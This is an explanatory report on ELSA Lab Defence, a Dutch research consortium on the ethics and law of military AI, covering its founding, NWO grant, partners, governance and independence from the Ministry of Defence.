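# ELSA Lab Defence: founding, partners and public funding

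## What is ELSA Lab Defence, and how was it founded?

ELSA Lab Defence is a Dutch research consortium that studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) of military AI. The Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research (TNO) leads the consortium, and its partners include universities, the Netherlands Defence Academy and the Ministry of Defence. The lab won a public research grant in January 2022 and started work that September. Four sister labs won grants in the same round, for work on public safety, the media, food and health.

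The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) is the public-private partnership that promoted the idea of ELSA labs. According to its *The Defence ELSA Lab* (2022), the lab's central question is how the Ministry of Defence can remain competitive with other militaries and keep a leading place in military innovation without giving up ethical, legal and societal values. So the lab did not set out to ask whether the Dutch armed forces should use AI at all. It left room for rejecting particular systems, since it promised to work out when an application is acceptable and when it is not.

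According to the same profile, it was unclear in 2022 which military AI systems were acceptable, and on what conditions. That uncertainty can lead a defence ministry to use too many systems in too many situations without considering the consequences, or to leave a system unused because the ministry knows too little about it or fears what might follow.

The profile names no real system, but the military uses of AI mentioned in Security Delta's *Two ELSA Labs on 'Human-Centered AI for an Inclusive Society'* (2022) can illustrate overuse and underuse. A force would be overusing AI if it gave every headquarters AI-assisted decision making before settling who answers for a bad recommendation. Sifting drone footage by hand because nobody could explain the software to the force's lawyers would be underuse. HCSS's *ELSA Lab Defence*, the Dutch version of the profile, says the uncertainty "leads to"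 overuse or underuse, while the English version says only that it "can". Neither version gives evidence that the Dutch armed forces had made either mistake.

### The planned research

The lab planned three lines of work. According to Security Delta, one was to monitor technological, military and societal developments around the world that could influence how people perceive military AI.

Another line of research directly studies those perceptions among the public and defence personnel, and how they change over time and across contexts. The plans in NL AIC's *Magazine ELSA Labs* (2023) include an annual public opinion survey.

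The largest promise is a method for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI with its ethical, legal and societal aspects in view. The method has to depend on context, since the same robot may be acceptable on one mission and unacceptable on another. The lab meant to adapt three existing approaches to defence:

- value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the values at stake, and whose values they are, while they develop a system;
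- explainable algorithms, whose results a person can trace back to reasons;
- human-machine teaming, the study of how people and machines can share a task.

NL AIC expected the results to feed into the requirements, specifications, purchase and use of equipment, and into courses and advice for soldiers, journalists and politicians.

In 4TU.Ethics' *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway* (2023), Ivana Akrum, a lab member at TNO, sketched how such a method might work in practice. Researchers first identify the values that matter for an application through interviews, workshops and existing frameworks. For this lab, Akrum suggested, those values might be safety, security and freedom. Designers then translate the values into norms, and the norms into design requirements. Because no single translation is correct, they record their choices and reasons so that others can check them. Next they assess the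 design's likely effects, including those that can't be measured, and revise the design before it is built. After deployment, they revisit the values periodically because values change. Akrum presented this as a first draft and said it was far from complete.

The lab planned to test its method on two case studies. The first concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous robots, which raise the questions of how much a machine may decide by itself and whether a person can still meaningfully intervene. The second concerns using AI to defend against cognitive warfare, meaning an adversary's attempts to influence what people believe and how they decide, for instance through disinformation. Akrum described early warning systems for such campaigns. By May 2023 the lab had a third case, decision-support systems, and Akrum's list specified that the robots were non-lethal. The list did not include weapons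 that pick their own human targets, the case that dominates public debate about military AI.

### The idea of an ELSA lab

The lab's founders based it on an existing model. ELSA research goes back to the human genome project, whose researchers wanted to study the social consequences of their biology alongside the biology. According to the magazine of the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), the Dutch universities' association started a programme on the digital society in 2016 that interested many researchers but failed to raise long-term funding. The coalition, which brings together government, companies, research institutions and civil society, took up the idea at the end of 2019.

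On 9 July 2021 the coalition presented a position paper, *ELSA Labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI*. The paper acknowledges that earlier ELSA projects had too often been add-ons to innovation programmes whose direction others had already set, and that some researchers saw them as a way to gain legitimacy. It also repeats a warning from the literature that such labs may become the "handmaidens" of new technologies. This warning is especially relevant to ELSA Lab Defence, because its central question starts from the wish to stay competitive.

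The editors' remedy was to work as a lab: bring in the people affected at the start, test in real settings, and build systems that can respond to opposition, a principle they called contestability by design. The coalition turned this into seven criteria for recognising an ELSA lab. Mondai's *ELSA Lab DEFENCE*, a page from an AI centre in Delft, gives them in full. In short:

1. The lab works on a challenge that society has put forward, such as health, jobs or security.
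2. It gathers its findings together with several kinds of stakeholder, validates them scientifically where possible, and shares them.
3. It develops solutions by a recognised design method and improves them in repeated rounds of practical testing.
4. The solutions centre on people and make real use of data and AI.
5. Research institutions, government, business and the public all take an active part and jointly see to the running of the lab.
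6. The lab communicates openly and holds a dialogue with society.
7. It takes responsibility for scaling up its solutions and passing them on.

The fifth criterion is the four-party model, or "quadruple helix", which adds the public to an older innovation model of universities, industry and government. Under the position paper, all four parties must share equal responsibility for developing and coordinating the work. NL AIC conceded that the public rarely takes part in AI practice. The position paper raises two further doubts about public participation: the citizens who turn up are those with the time and interest, and a useful debate about AI requires some basic knowledge of it.

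The model is even harder to apply in defence. When the coalition profiled the lab in March 2022, the consortium had not yet asked companies to join its advisory council. A lab that deals with military systems also cannot publish everything, despite the sixth criterion. The lab's policy, as stated in NL AIC's magazine, is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary".

### From the workshops to the first congress

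The opportunity to set up a defence lab came from a call for research proposals. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) is the public body that assesses proposals and awards research grants. NWO's *Onderzoek op Routes door Consortia 2025* (2025) records that since 2018 it has run the Dutch Research Agenda (NWA), a national programme, for the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. One of the programme's four lines consists of themes that NWO develops with other parts of government.

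Within that line, NWO and the coalition launched the 2021 call "Human-centred AI for an inclusive society – towards an ecosystem of trust". According to NL AIC, five ministries had initiated it, including the Ministry of Defence.

In the last full week of August 2021 Security Delta, a network of security organisations in The Hague, held three workshops there for would-be applicants in peace, justice and security. More than forty people came. The ministries of Defence and of Justice and Security helped to organise the workshops, so they were encouraging work in the future lab's field before anyone had submitted a proposal. According to Security Delta's *Consortia Prepare for NWA Synergy Programma Call on AI at HSD Campus* (2021), applicants had to register their initiatives by 2 September, attend a compulsory matchmaking session on 9 September and submit full proposals by 4 November.

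NWO announced the result on 28 January 2022. Its independent assessment committee had chosen five projects, which received just over €10.9 million in total, according to CWI's *More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs* (2022). Security Delta, with support from the city of The Hague, had helped two of the five find partners: the defence lab and the Rotterdam lab on public safety. The coalition published its profile of the defence lab on 29 March.

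Work officially began in September 2022, according to Security Delta's *ELSA Lab Defence for Responsible AI Usage Officially Launched*. NL AIC's *The importance of a human-centric approach to AI* dates the start of the first five labs to early 2022, which better fits when the funding was awarded than when work began. *ELSA Lab Defence*, the project page of the Asser Institute, a partner, gives June 2023, perhaps because the institute's own share began later. Only the September 2022 date comes from a report of the launch itself.

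Security Delta's report also invited readers to a joint kick-off of the ELSA labs on 14 October. The first national congress followed on 1 December at the Brightlands Smart Services Campus. Akrum, then new to TNO, had believed that the "grand idea" of an ELSA methodology was specific to the defence lab. At the congress, Akrum learned that the other labs wanted more or less the same thing and, as the 4TU.Ethics post recalls, that no one seemed to know how to achieve it. A joint network project to draw up a common blueprint for ELSA labs was due to start a month later.

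### Recognition and money

Akrum counted 22 ELSA labs at that congress. Only five had won money in the 2021 call. The Ministry of the Interior directly funded a sixth, on poverty and debt, and NL AIC put the number of labs with government funding at six. The other sixteen were recognised but had no state grant.

That recognition is the NL AIC Label, the coalition's formal statement that an activity fits its goals or meets its quality standard. The label does not entitle its holder to funding. The coalition gave out the first six labels in the summer of 2021, including one to the AI, Media & Democracy Lab in Amsterdam, as Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *AI, Media & Democracy Lab receives ELSA Lab status* (2021) reports. Of those six labs, only the Amsterdam lab later won a grant in the call. The defence lab was not among the six, but it had its label by the time of the March 2022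 profile. The coalition had reason to give out many labels, since it wanted 25 ELSA labs by 2027 and later raised the target to 30.

A consortium under TNO won the grant for ELSA Lab Defence in a call that the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) launched jointly with NWO. NL AIC had developed the Dutch version of the ELSA lab and written the criteria. Part of the money for the call was start-up funding that the Ministry of Economic Affairs had made available to the coalition. While the call was open, NL AIC stated explicitly that NWO would allocate the funds by its own criteria and that the coalition had no role in choosing projects. Náhani Oosterwijk, who coordinated the coalition's working group on human-centred AI, later described the labs as completely independent in Computer Weekly's *Netherlands coalition aims to demystify artificial intelligence*, saying "we have no ownership of the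 labs". NL AIC's own publications can still give the impression that it founded and paid for the defence lab. In a 2022 interview it promised two further calls "from NL AIC", and in its profile of the lab it congratulates the consortium on the label and the grant in consecutive paragraphs.

This separation was procedural, and the people involved overlapped. Natali Helberger, an editor of the coalition's position paper, led the winning media lab. Mirjam Plantinga, who led the winning health lab in Groningen, appears in the 2023 magazine as a member of the same working group. Neither belonged to the defence consortium, which was more closely tied to one of the ministries behind the call.

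## Who pays for the lab, how much, and until when?

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) pays for ELSA Lab Defence with a public research grant. The grant is probably a little over €2 million and most likely runs until 2027. The amount and end date are uncertain because the partners mostly announced one total for all five winning labs and have given different durations.

### Where the money came from

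Five ministries initiated the 2021 call: Economic Affairs and Climate Policy; Defence; Justice and Security; the Interior and Kingdom Relations; and Education, Culture and Science. But when NL AIC announced the winners, the only ministry money it identified was start-up funding from Economic Affairs, and it did not say how much of the programme that covered. The rest presumably came from the Dutch Research Agenda's budget, though other ministries may also have contributed.

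The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, was no more specific. Its *Research funding for ELSA Lab Defence project on military artificial intelligence* (2022) describes the five ministries as "spearheading" the initiative. These announcements do not show whether the Ministry of Defence put any money into the call.

NWO's independent committee then chose the winners. The researchers wrote their own proposal and competed for the money, so Leiden University's project page is misleading when it describes the lab as "commissioned" by the research council. But government chose the broad fields in which researchers could propose work. According to Holland High Tech's *Announcement of NGF Call for Proposals* (2023), which took its text from NWO, demand from public parties drives all five labs.

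The call also required the research to support technological innovations that safeguard public values and constitutional rights, respect human rights and strengthen them where possible, and have public support. According to Security Delta, applicants had to work on concrete cases and develop solutions that others could generalise and scale up.

These terms rest on the assumption that the innovation will go ahead. When NL AIC invited researchers to apply, it cited the national ambition of a leading position in AI, so a proposal to study whether the armed forces should do without AI would have been a poor fit. The condition about public support is the hardest for a defence lab to meet, because the public sees little of the systems it is supposed to support. The lab's planned opinion survey could at least measure that support.

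### The call's categories and winners

NWO divided the grants into four categories: Defence; Justice and Security; Culture and Media; and other societal challenges. All four fell under a broader theme, which NL AIC translated as "Economy and Local Government" and the University of Amsterdam as "Economy, Domestic Governance". The labels seem to match the list of ministries. The ministries of Defence and Justice each have a category, Culture and Media belongs to the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, and the broader theme covers Economic Affairs and the Interior.

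| Category | Winning lab | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | ELSA Lab Defence | J. van Diggelen, TNO |
| Justice and Security | AI for Multi-Agency Public Safety issues (AI-MAPS) | G. Jacobs, Erasmus University Rotterdam |
| Culture and Media | The AI, Media & Democracy Lab | N. Helberger, University of Amsterdam |
| Other societal challenges | Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Food Systems (AI4SFS) | V. Blok, Wageningen University |
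| Other societal challenges | ELSA AI Lab Northern Netherlands (ELSA-NN) | M. Plantinga, University Medical Center Groningen |

One proposal won in each of the three named fields, and two won in the open category. This suggests that NWO had reserved a place for each field. If so, the defence consortium competed only with other defence proposals. NL AIC did not report how many of those there were, so it is hard to tell how strong the competition was.

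### The size of the grant

In August 2021, while the consortia were still forming, Security Delta reported that €11.73 million was available for five labs of about €2 million each. The awards came to just over €10.9 million, which left about €0.8 million. NWO may have kept this for the project that now links the five labs, but Security Delta did not mention such a project when it described the budget.

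Dividing €10.9 million by five gives an average of about €2.18 million per lab. That is about €0.36 million a year over six years, or €0.44 million a year over five. These are only averages, since NWO did not have to give each lab the same amount.

The University of Amsterdam put the grant for one sister lab, the AI, Media & Democracy Lab, at €2.1 million. UMCG, the university hospital in Groningen, put the grant for another, the northern health lab, at "over 2 million Euros" in its news item *Network project 'Generating impact with ELSA labs' honoured by NWO*. If the Amsterdam lab received €2.1 million, the other four shared about €8.8 million, or €2.2 million each on average. The grants were therefore probably similar, though those four could still have received noticeably different amounts.

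Neither NL AIC nor the Asser Institute named an amount for the defence lab when they announced the award. Leiden University, which takes part in both the defence lab and AI-MAPS, told its staff that NWO had granted the five projects "2.1M€ each". That adds up to €10.5 million, about €0.4 million short of the total. Leiden may have cut the average off after the first decimal, or assumed that the Amsterdam figure applied to all five projects. Its figure is good evidence that the defence lab received something over €2 million, but the exact amount would have to come from NWO's grant records.

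These announcements also leave out what the partners contribute. The lab's total budget could be larger than its grant, because partners can provide staff time, data or equipment that NWO's figure doesn't include. This is the more important gap because the consortium includes the Ministry of Defence, which could be supporting the lab in kind even if it paid nothing towards the call.

One known expense is a PhD position at Tilburg University and the Netherlands Defence Academy. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague and another of the partners, advertised it as fully funded and part of the "NWO-funded project". The candidate would develop explainable algorithms. NL AIC listed nine organisations in the consortium, including TNO. If the defence lab received the average and the nine divided it equally, each would have between €40,000 and €50,000 a year. The real division is surely less equal, but a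 sum of this size pays for some research posts at existing institutions, not for an institute with its own staff.

### When the grant ends

The partners have given four different accounts of the lab's duration:

| Source | Length | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| NL AIC and Asser Institute, announcements of the award | five to six years, for all five labs | none |
| Leiden University, message to staff | five years | starts in 2022 |
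| Leiden University's project page | "4-year" project | 2022–2027 |
| Asser Institute's project page | none | started June 2023 |

Most of these can be reconciled. The range of five to six years covers five separate projects, so some could run for six years while the defence lab runs for five. Five years from the launch in September 2022 is September 2027, which matches Leiden's message to its staff and the dates on its project page.

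The "4-year" label is harder to explain because it contradicts the dates printed beside it. It may refer to a research post, since PhD positions in the Netherlands usually last four years. The Asser Institute's project page gives a June 2023 start, and four years from then would also end in 2027. But neither Leiden nor the Asser Institute explains its figure, so any link between the two is a guess.

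The lab is most likely in its fifth and last year as of December 2026. If its term is six years, it would run until September 2028. Neither partner's project page mentions an extension.

According to NL AIC, the lab is to become an independent advisory agency that gives tailored recommendations on military systems, because the technology keeps developing and standard answers would not be enough. That work has no natural end, so the agency would need a steady income after the research grant stops in 2027 or 2028.

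### The network project

NWO also expected the winners of the 2021 call to submit a joint proposal in June 2022 for a network project, which would generalise their results and help to scale up their solutions. NWO approved the proposal later that year. According to NL AIC, the network has a separate grant with a six-year term. Wageningen University & Research's *Generating impact with ELSA labs* gives its start date as 1 January 2023. The network should therefore run until the end of 2028, more than a year longer than the defence lab if the lab closes in September 2027.

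Mirjam Plantinga of the Groningen lab leads the project with Astrid Boeijen and Maurice Groten of the Brightlands AI Hub. The other consortium members are the leaders of the other four labs, including Van Diggelen of TNO. The project's two products are a blueprint for an ELSA lab and a learning network through which the labs share their findings. The blueprint is a set of principles on how the parties cooperate, which methods they use, how they achieve impact and how a lab keeps going.

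This grant is a second, indirect source of public money for the defence lab. It funds work on ELSA labs in general, and NL AIC named TNO as the participant, not the defence consortium as a whole. Neither NL AIC nor UMCG gave the amount when they announced the grant, so it can't be added to the lab's budget. The project could still help the lab plan for when its own grant ends, since the blueprint is supposed to cover how a lab sustains itself.

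### Later public money

The 2021 call was the first of three that NWO planned on human-centred AI. The second drew on AiNed, the AI programme of the National Growth Fund, through which the Dutch government invests in projects meant to produce long-term economic growth. In January 2023 Holland High Tech reported a budget of about €8 million for an expected four labs, again about €2 million each. This time at least half of the labs would work on questions from companies that develop AI for the market.

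The call was due to open at the end of March 2023 but started much later. By the time applicants could register their plans, the budget that the trade magazine Computable reported had fallen to €6.8 million. The deadline for proposals was 1 October 2024, according to *NGF AiNed ELSA Labs*, a notice from the ILLC, a research institute at the University of Amsterdam. On 28 March 2025, NWO announced funding for a lab on AI in the technical industry, with researchers from three universities and thirteen industrial partners. That lab has a total budget of €2.4 million for five years, according to the University of Groningen's *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers* (2025).

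The industry lab, at €0.48 million a year, looks slightly better funded than the average winner of the 2021 call, but the comparison is loose because a total budget may include contributions from the companies, while the €10.9 million of 2022 was grant money alone. The second call also offered the defence lab no obvious way to continue. Computable listed the call's fields as health and care; mobility, transport and logistics; the technical industry; and energy and sustainability, which left out defence. Every project also had to have a clear economic impact.

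In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence made €35 million available for new NWO research programmes, according to Holland High Tech's *NWO contributes to a strong and smart Defense through knowledge and innovation* (2025). The Dutch government's advisory council for science, technology and innovation had called for closer cooperation between the ministry and research institutions, and the government was raising the defence budget by €3.4 billion because of the worsening security situation. The €35 million is more than three times what all five ELSA labs received together, and about sixteen times what the average lab received.

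Its purpose is also different. NWO used €5 million to expand an existing programme on high-performance materials and began to prepare others on quantum technology and resilience. The ministry's wider research priorities include intelligent systems, which would cover much of military AI. NWO mentioned no ethical or legal research in the announcement, although a programme on resilience might include some.

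In June 2026 NWO made more than €15 million available under the materials programme for ten projects on materials that are lighter, stronger and easier to repair, according to *TU/e receives NWO funding for defense research* in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology. That is about €1.5 million per project, less than the average ELSA lab received in 2022. A grant of about €2 million is therefore not small for a single Dutch defence research project. However, the 2021 call funded only one lab on the ethics and law of military AI, compared with ten projects in the materials round.

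## Which organisations take part, what does each do, and who runs the lab?

Nine organisations take part in ELSA Lab Defence. Six do the research: TNO, Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), Leiden University, the Asser Institute, The Hague University of Applied Sciences and the Netherlands Defence Academy. TNO also manages the project. The Ministry of Defence, the think tank HCSS and the network Security Delta mainly advise. No company or civil society organisation is a partner, although under the four-party model business and the public should help run an ELSA lab.

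### The partners and their people

When NL AIC announced the grants in January 2022, it listed these nine organisations but named only one person, project leader Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO. The coalition's profile of the lab, published in March, named more people. The Dutch version on the HCSS website has the fullest list, with sixteen people.

| Partner | Type | Contribution | People named in 2022 |
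|---|---|---|---|
| TNO | applied research organisation | technology, project management | Jurriaan van Diggelen, Martijn van Emmerik, Marlijn Heijnen |
| TU Delft | university | ethics | Jeroen van den Hoven, Mark Neerincx, Filippo Santoni de Sio |
| Leiden University | university | law | Bart Custers, Eduard Fosch Villaronga |
| Asser Institute | institute for international law | law, case studies, training | Berenice Boutin |
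| The Hague University of Applied Sciences | university of applied sciences | society, opinion survey | Elif Kiesow-Cortez |
| Netherlands Defence Academy | military academy | technology | Roy Lindelauf |
| Ministry of Defence | ministry | knowledge of defence, advice | Rob Ceuleers, Fenna Leijten, Merle Zwiers |
| HCSS | think tank | strategy, advice | Tim Sweijs |
| Security Delta (HSD) | network of security organisations | advice, outreach, contacts with business | Marlou Snelders |

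The English version has only eleven names, because it leaves out everyone from the ministry, HCSS and Security Delta. Those three organisations later formed the lab's advisory board, so the split between researchers and advisers probably existed from the start.

The fields in the table are broad. For example, the table lists TU Delft's field as ethics, but Neerincx, who appears under TU Delft, studies how people work together with robots and software and is also a principal scientist at TNO.

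Some of the people have changed since 2022. Leiden University first told its staff that Custers, of its law and technology centre eLaw, would take part, but its project page now lists Henning Lahmann as the contact. Ivana Akrum joined the TNO team in 2022 to study ELSA methods and manage the website.

Boutin was to lead the Asser Institute's share of the work. Kwik now works at the institute as a researcher for the lab, according to its staff profile *Jonathan Kwik*. Kwik wrote a doctorate on the lawful use of weapons with built-in AI, so the lab has a specialist in weapons law, although the robots in its case study are non-lethal. The profile does not describe Kwik as Boutin's successor, and both may be involved.

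### How the partners divide the work

The lab needs several disciplines because its method has to apply rules from one field in another. The Netherlands AI Coalition's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (2024) describes the problem as how to translate legislation into design requirements and how those requirements relate to military doctrine and training. A lawyer can explain what the laws of war require of a robot's operator. An engineer then has to build a robot that allows the operator to comply, and the armed forces have to train people to use it that way.

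TNO's researchers have worked on the engineering side of this work. In 2024 Akrum and Heijnen were studying team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who does what in a team of people and machines. The diagram printed with their interview goes from performing a task and monitoring the surroundings, through giving and explaining advice, to making a decision. Such a pattern could guide the design of a decision-support system so that a person keeps meaningful control. Akrum and Heijnen were still trying to find out whether patterns could solve ethical and legal problems in the military.

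The Asser Institute has the most detailed task of any partner. When it announced the grant, it said it would refine the method, apply it to specific cases and test it through exercises, simulations and training for people in defence and policy (Asser Institute, 2022). Boutin wanted these activities to teach armed forces and policymakers what they could do with AI while respecting safety, human autonomy and fundamental rights. The work would build on DILEMA, an earlier project at the institute.

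The institute also planned a platform to advise defence and policy staff on individual projects. This is closer than any of the partners' other published tasks to the independent advisory agency that the lab hopes to become.

The Hague University of Applied Sciences is responsible for the yearly public opinion survey, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition's *Magazine ELSA Labs september 2023* (2023). This gives the university more direct contact with the public than any other partner has.

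The Defence Academy shares the PhD position on explainable algorithms with Tilburg University. Their advertisement on the HCSS website said three people would lead the project: Lindelauf of the academy, Marie Postma of Tilburg, and Sweijs, who works for both HCSS and the academy's War Studies Research Centre. The project was to be about cognitive warfare. The candidate would look for patterns and analyse networks in publicly available data, and would also consider the ethical, legal and societal consequences of using the algorithms. The contract was for one year, with three more after a good evaluation. The post gives one junior researcher both the technical and the ethical work, which the consortium as a whole divides between institutions.

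Security Delta helped the consortium find partners before it applied for the grant. At the launch in September 2022, Security Delta described itself as a "cooperation partner" that would facilitate discussions, coordinate efforts and spread the findings. It would also help involve industry and societal partners, the two groups missing from the consortium.

### Why the lists of partners differ

NATO was probably never a member of the consortium. Security Delta's report on the launch includes it among the parties involved, but the funding announcement and the Asser Institute's list do not. The Dutch profile mentions active cooperation with NATO where the English one mentions relationships with the ministries of Defence and Foreign Affairs. In 2023 the Netherlands AI Coalition named NATO, the Global Partnership on AI and the American military's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center among the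 international organisations with which the lab hoped to exchange best practices. The cooperation with NATO led to at least one event, a workshop in London from 8 to 10 November 2023.

Tilburg University's status is less clear. The coalition's 2023 magazine includes it among the partners that develop the method, but omits it from a separate list of academic partners on the same page. The PhD position probably explains this difference. Tilburg and the Defence Academy accepted applicants who expected to finish their master's degree before August 2023, which suggests that they advertised the post in late 2022 or 2023. Tilburg therefore probably joined through this single post, well after NWO had awarded the grant. The magazine also lists "The Hague High School", which is a mistranslation of the Dutch name of The Hague University of Applied Sciences and not another partner.

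A more important difference is that NL AIC's funding announcement described the ministry, HCSS and Security Delta as partners, while the 2023 magazine calls them external stakeholders of the consortium. "External stakeholders" fits their work better, since they advise on the method and help to evaluate it, though the term can make them sound more detached than they are.

### Who runs the lab

TNO manages and coordinates the project. The funding announcement places Van Diggelen at TNO in The Hague, while both magazines locate the lab in Soesterberg, where TNO has a laboratory for teamwork between people and machines.

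It is less clear who leads the lab from day to day. Van Diggelen was the project leader in 2022 and, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition, represented TNO in the consortium for the joint network project. In September 2023 the magazine named Neerincx as the lab's contact. A year later the coalition introduced Heijnen as a researcher and "a project lead", which suggests there was more than one. Neither magazine reports that Van Diggelen had stepped down. The job may have passed to someone else or several people may share it, but all three work for TNO.

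The project is divided into work packages, each with its own tasks, as large research grants usually are. Below the PhD advertisement, HCSS says that Sweijs advises on these packages, but it does not list them. They may follow the lab's three lines of research, and the Asser Institute's cases, exercises and advice platform could well form another package.

The partners meet in a General Assembly every quarter, according to the 2024 magazine. The 2023 edition mentions only a yearly general meeting with the advisory board to evaluate the results. Both can be true if the board joins one of the four quarterly meetings. The coalition did not explain how the assembly decides or whether every partner has a vote.

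Between meetings the team works online and at several sites, including Soesterberg, TU Delft, Leiden's law faculty and military bases such as the Defence Helicopter Command at Gilze-Rijen. Access to a working base helps research on how soldiers use AI, and the lab could hardly get that access without the ministry's cooperation.

### The advisory board

The lab originally wanted the defence industry on its advisory board. In March 2022, NL AIC wrote that the consortium would ask small and large defence companies to join during the project. By the launch that September, Security Delta mentioned only small and medium-sized defence organisations.

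The board was formed without companies. In September 2023 the Netherlands AI Coalition reported that it "currently" consisted of the Ministry of Defence, HCSS and Security Delta, which left room for others to join. HCSS identified Sweijs as its member. The people named for the ministry and Security Delta in 2022 may represent them on the board, but the coalition did not say so. Its 2024 chapter on the lab does not mention the board, so the latest published membership is from 2023, and companies may have joined since.

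The board advises the lab and provides knowledge of defence. When the lab reaches an evaluation phase, the board's three organisations and TNO judge the method together and recommend improvements. Although the board's role is nominally advisory, its approval is one of the lab's own criteria for success. According to the 2023 magazine, the lab will have succeeded if its solutions are viable, can be implemented and work, and if the board accepts them into practice.

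That would be a stronger test if the board were more independent of the work. Sweijs sits on the board and also co-leads the PhD project, and so could end up judging research that Sweijs helped to direct. Such overlap is common in a small field, and someone who knows the project well may give better advice. But a member with no part in the research would be a better judge of it, and the 2023 board had no obvious member of that kind, since all three of its organisations had been partners from the beginning.

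### Business and the public

Research is well represented in the defence lab, and the ministry represents government. The other two parties in the model, business and the public, have no partner of their own.

Of the five winners of the 2021 call, the defence lab listed the fewest organisations and was the only one that listed no company. AI-MAPS, the public safety lab, listed 26 organisations, including Google, Nokia, Deloitte and several smaller technology firms. The media lab listed the broadcaster RTL and the publisher DPG Media. The food lab listed a farmers' association, ZLTO, and the northern health lab listed organisations that represent patients.

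Inexperience with companies is unlikely to be the reason, because five of the nine defence partners (TNO, TU Delft, Leiden University, The Hague University of Applied Sciences and Security Delta) also belong to AI-MAPS. TU Delft's *First round of ELSA Labs awarded* (2022) describes both labs as places where researchers, government and businesses work together, although this was still a plan for the defence lab.

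Bringing in defence companies called for care, because the lab's method should eventually influence what the armed forces buy, and a manufacturer that helped to write it could favour its own products. But companies build many of the systems the method would apply to, and if their engineers find it unworkable, the lab needs to know before the ministry puts it into a contract. Seats on an advisory board were a reasonable compromise, because companies could comment on the method without controlling it.

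The lab has presented itself as a "public-private initiative", a phrase used on the Mondai and HCSS pages. The label is defensible if HCSS and Security Delta count as the private side, since neither is a government body, but neither makes military AI. On the 4TU.Ethics blog, Akrum describes ELSA labs as consortia that include companies and civil society parties, which fits the sister labs better than Akrum's own lab.

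The lab planned to involve the public through the yearly survey, local events, and conferences and workshops where people could respond to its findings. According to NL AIC, the Ministry of Defence wanted to discuss military AI with society and saw a role in this for the ELSA labs, where members of the public and social organisations could say what they thought needed attention. Interested parties could also apply to join the consortium through the lab's website, according to Security Delta's launch report.

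The lab's best documented contact with civil society was at two international workshops in 2023. The first took place on 15 and 16 February at REAIM, a conference in The Hague on responsible military AI, and the second was the London workshop with NATO. The Netherlands AI Coalition said the participants came from civil society, the military, research and engineering, but did not name their organisations. Some of the engineers may have come from companies, which would make these workshops the lab's first recorded contact with business as well.

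The fifth criterion for an ELSA lab requires people to help manage the lab, not just express an opinion through surveys and workshops. On a strict reading, the defence lab did not meet that criterion in 2023, although it had held the coalition's label since at least March 2022. On the form explaining how they met the criteria, labs were asked which of the four parties take part and how they share responsibility. In its answer in the 2023 magazine, the defence lab listed its academic partners, its advisory board and TNO. The media lab's answer included media companies, civil society and citizens.

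## How independent is the lab of the Ministry of Defence?

ELSA Lab Defence won its grant through an independent assessment, but the Ministry of Defence is a partner in the lab, helps to judge its results and is the main organisation it hopes to advise. The founders promised an independent advisory agency. Neither the ministry's papers to Parliament nor the partners' project pages show that it exists yet.

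### The promised agency

In March 2022 NL AIC said the lab would first develop a "future-proof, independent, advisory ecosystem" for the responsible use of military AI, and would in time become an independent advisory agency. NL AIC did not define "ecosystem". HCSS adds only that it consists of multidisciplinary partners, so the word probably means the consortium and the organisations around it. In that case the ministry is part of the ecosystem, and it is unclear whom the ecosystem is independent of. An agency could at least have its own director, budget and rules, but the founders did not set these out.

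They rejected standard answers because acceptability depends on context and because the technology keeps changing. An early warning system for disinformation, for example, might be acceptable when it scans a hostile state's propaganda channels and unacceptable when it scans what Dutch citizens write about their own government. A general approval would miss that difference and might not fit the next version of the software. The agency would therefore look at each system in the setting where the armed forces want to use it.

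Tailored advice makes an adviser's independence more important. Outsiders can check whether a system meets a published rule, but with tailored advice they have to trust the adviser's judgement, and in defence they may never see the facts behind it.

It is also unclear how much power the founders had in mind. The English profile calls for "regulatory authorities" that give tailored advice, while the Dutch version on the HCSS website refers to regulatory *and advisory* bodies. The ministry can ignore an adviser, but not a regulator with the power to forbid the use of a system. A research consortium cannot give itself legal powers, so advice is the safer reading.

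### The ministry's roles

The ministry helped start the 2021 call and organise the workshops that prepared applicants for it. It then joined the consortium and took a seat on the advisory board. It is also the intended user of the lab's advice, since the lab wants to influence how the armed forces specify, buy and use equipment.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence is also the parent organisation of the Netherlands Defence Academy, one of the lab's six research partners. The ministry's *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, published in May 2023, counts the academy as in-house expertise. The academy's researchers may well criticise military policy, but they belong to the organisation they are criticising.

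The ministry's tie to TNO may matter more, because TNO leads the lab. According to the strategy, the ministry funds research on data science and AI at TNO, in close cooperation with the ministry's end users. TNO therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the ministry, whoever pays for this project. It has more to lose from a damaging finding than a partner without such funding, though that is not evidence that it would soften one.

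The ministry also writes in the strategy that it invests in knowledge at universities through the "synergy theme AI" of the Dutch Research Agenda. That is very probably the programme that funded the lab through the 2021 call, which Security Delta had announced as a "Synergy" call on AI. Defence money may therefore have helped fund the call, but the ministry does not name the call or give an amount.

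The ministry also worked with NL AIC, the coalition that gave the lab its label, to set up a working group on defence. The group's first matchmaking meeting explored cooperation with the armed forces under the "triple-helix" model, an older model that leaves out the public.

### The grant and the research questions

The lab's independence from the ministry is best documented for the award of the grant, where NWO's committee, rather than the ministry, chose the winners. The ministry had influence earlier, when it helped to bring about a call with a separate category for defence.

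It is less clear how independent the lab is in its choice of research questions. The consortium wrote its own proposal, but the proposal's central question, how to stay competitive without giving up values, is one a defence ministry would naturally ask. A citizen might first ask which military uses of AI the country should give up, even if it would lose an advantage by doing so.

The case studies also fit the ministry's priorities. Its 2023 strategy has five areas of application: unmanned autonomous systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics and maintenance, business operations, and safety. The lab's robot case falls under the first area and its decision-support case under the second. The robot case can't have come from the strategy, because the lab had planned it in 2022. The researchers may simply have chosen cases that matter to the armed forces.

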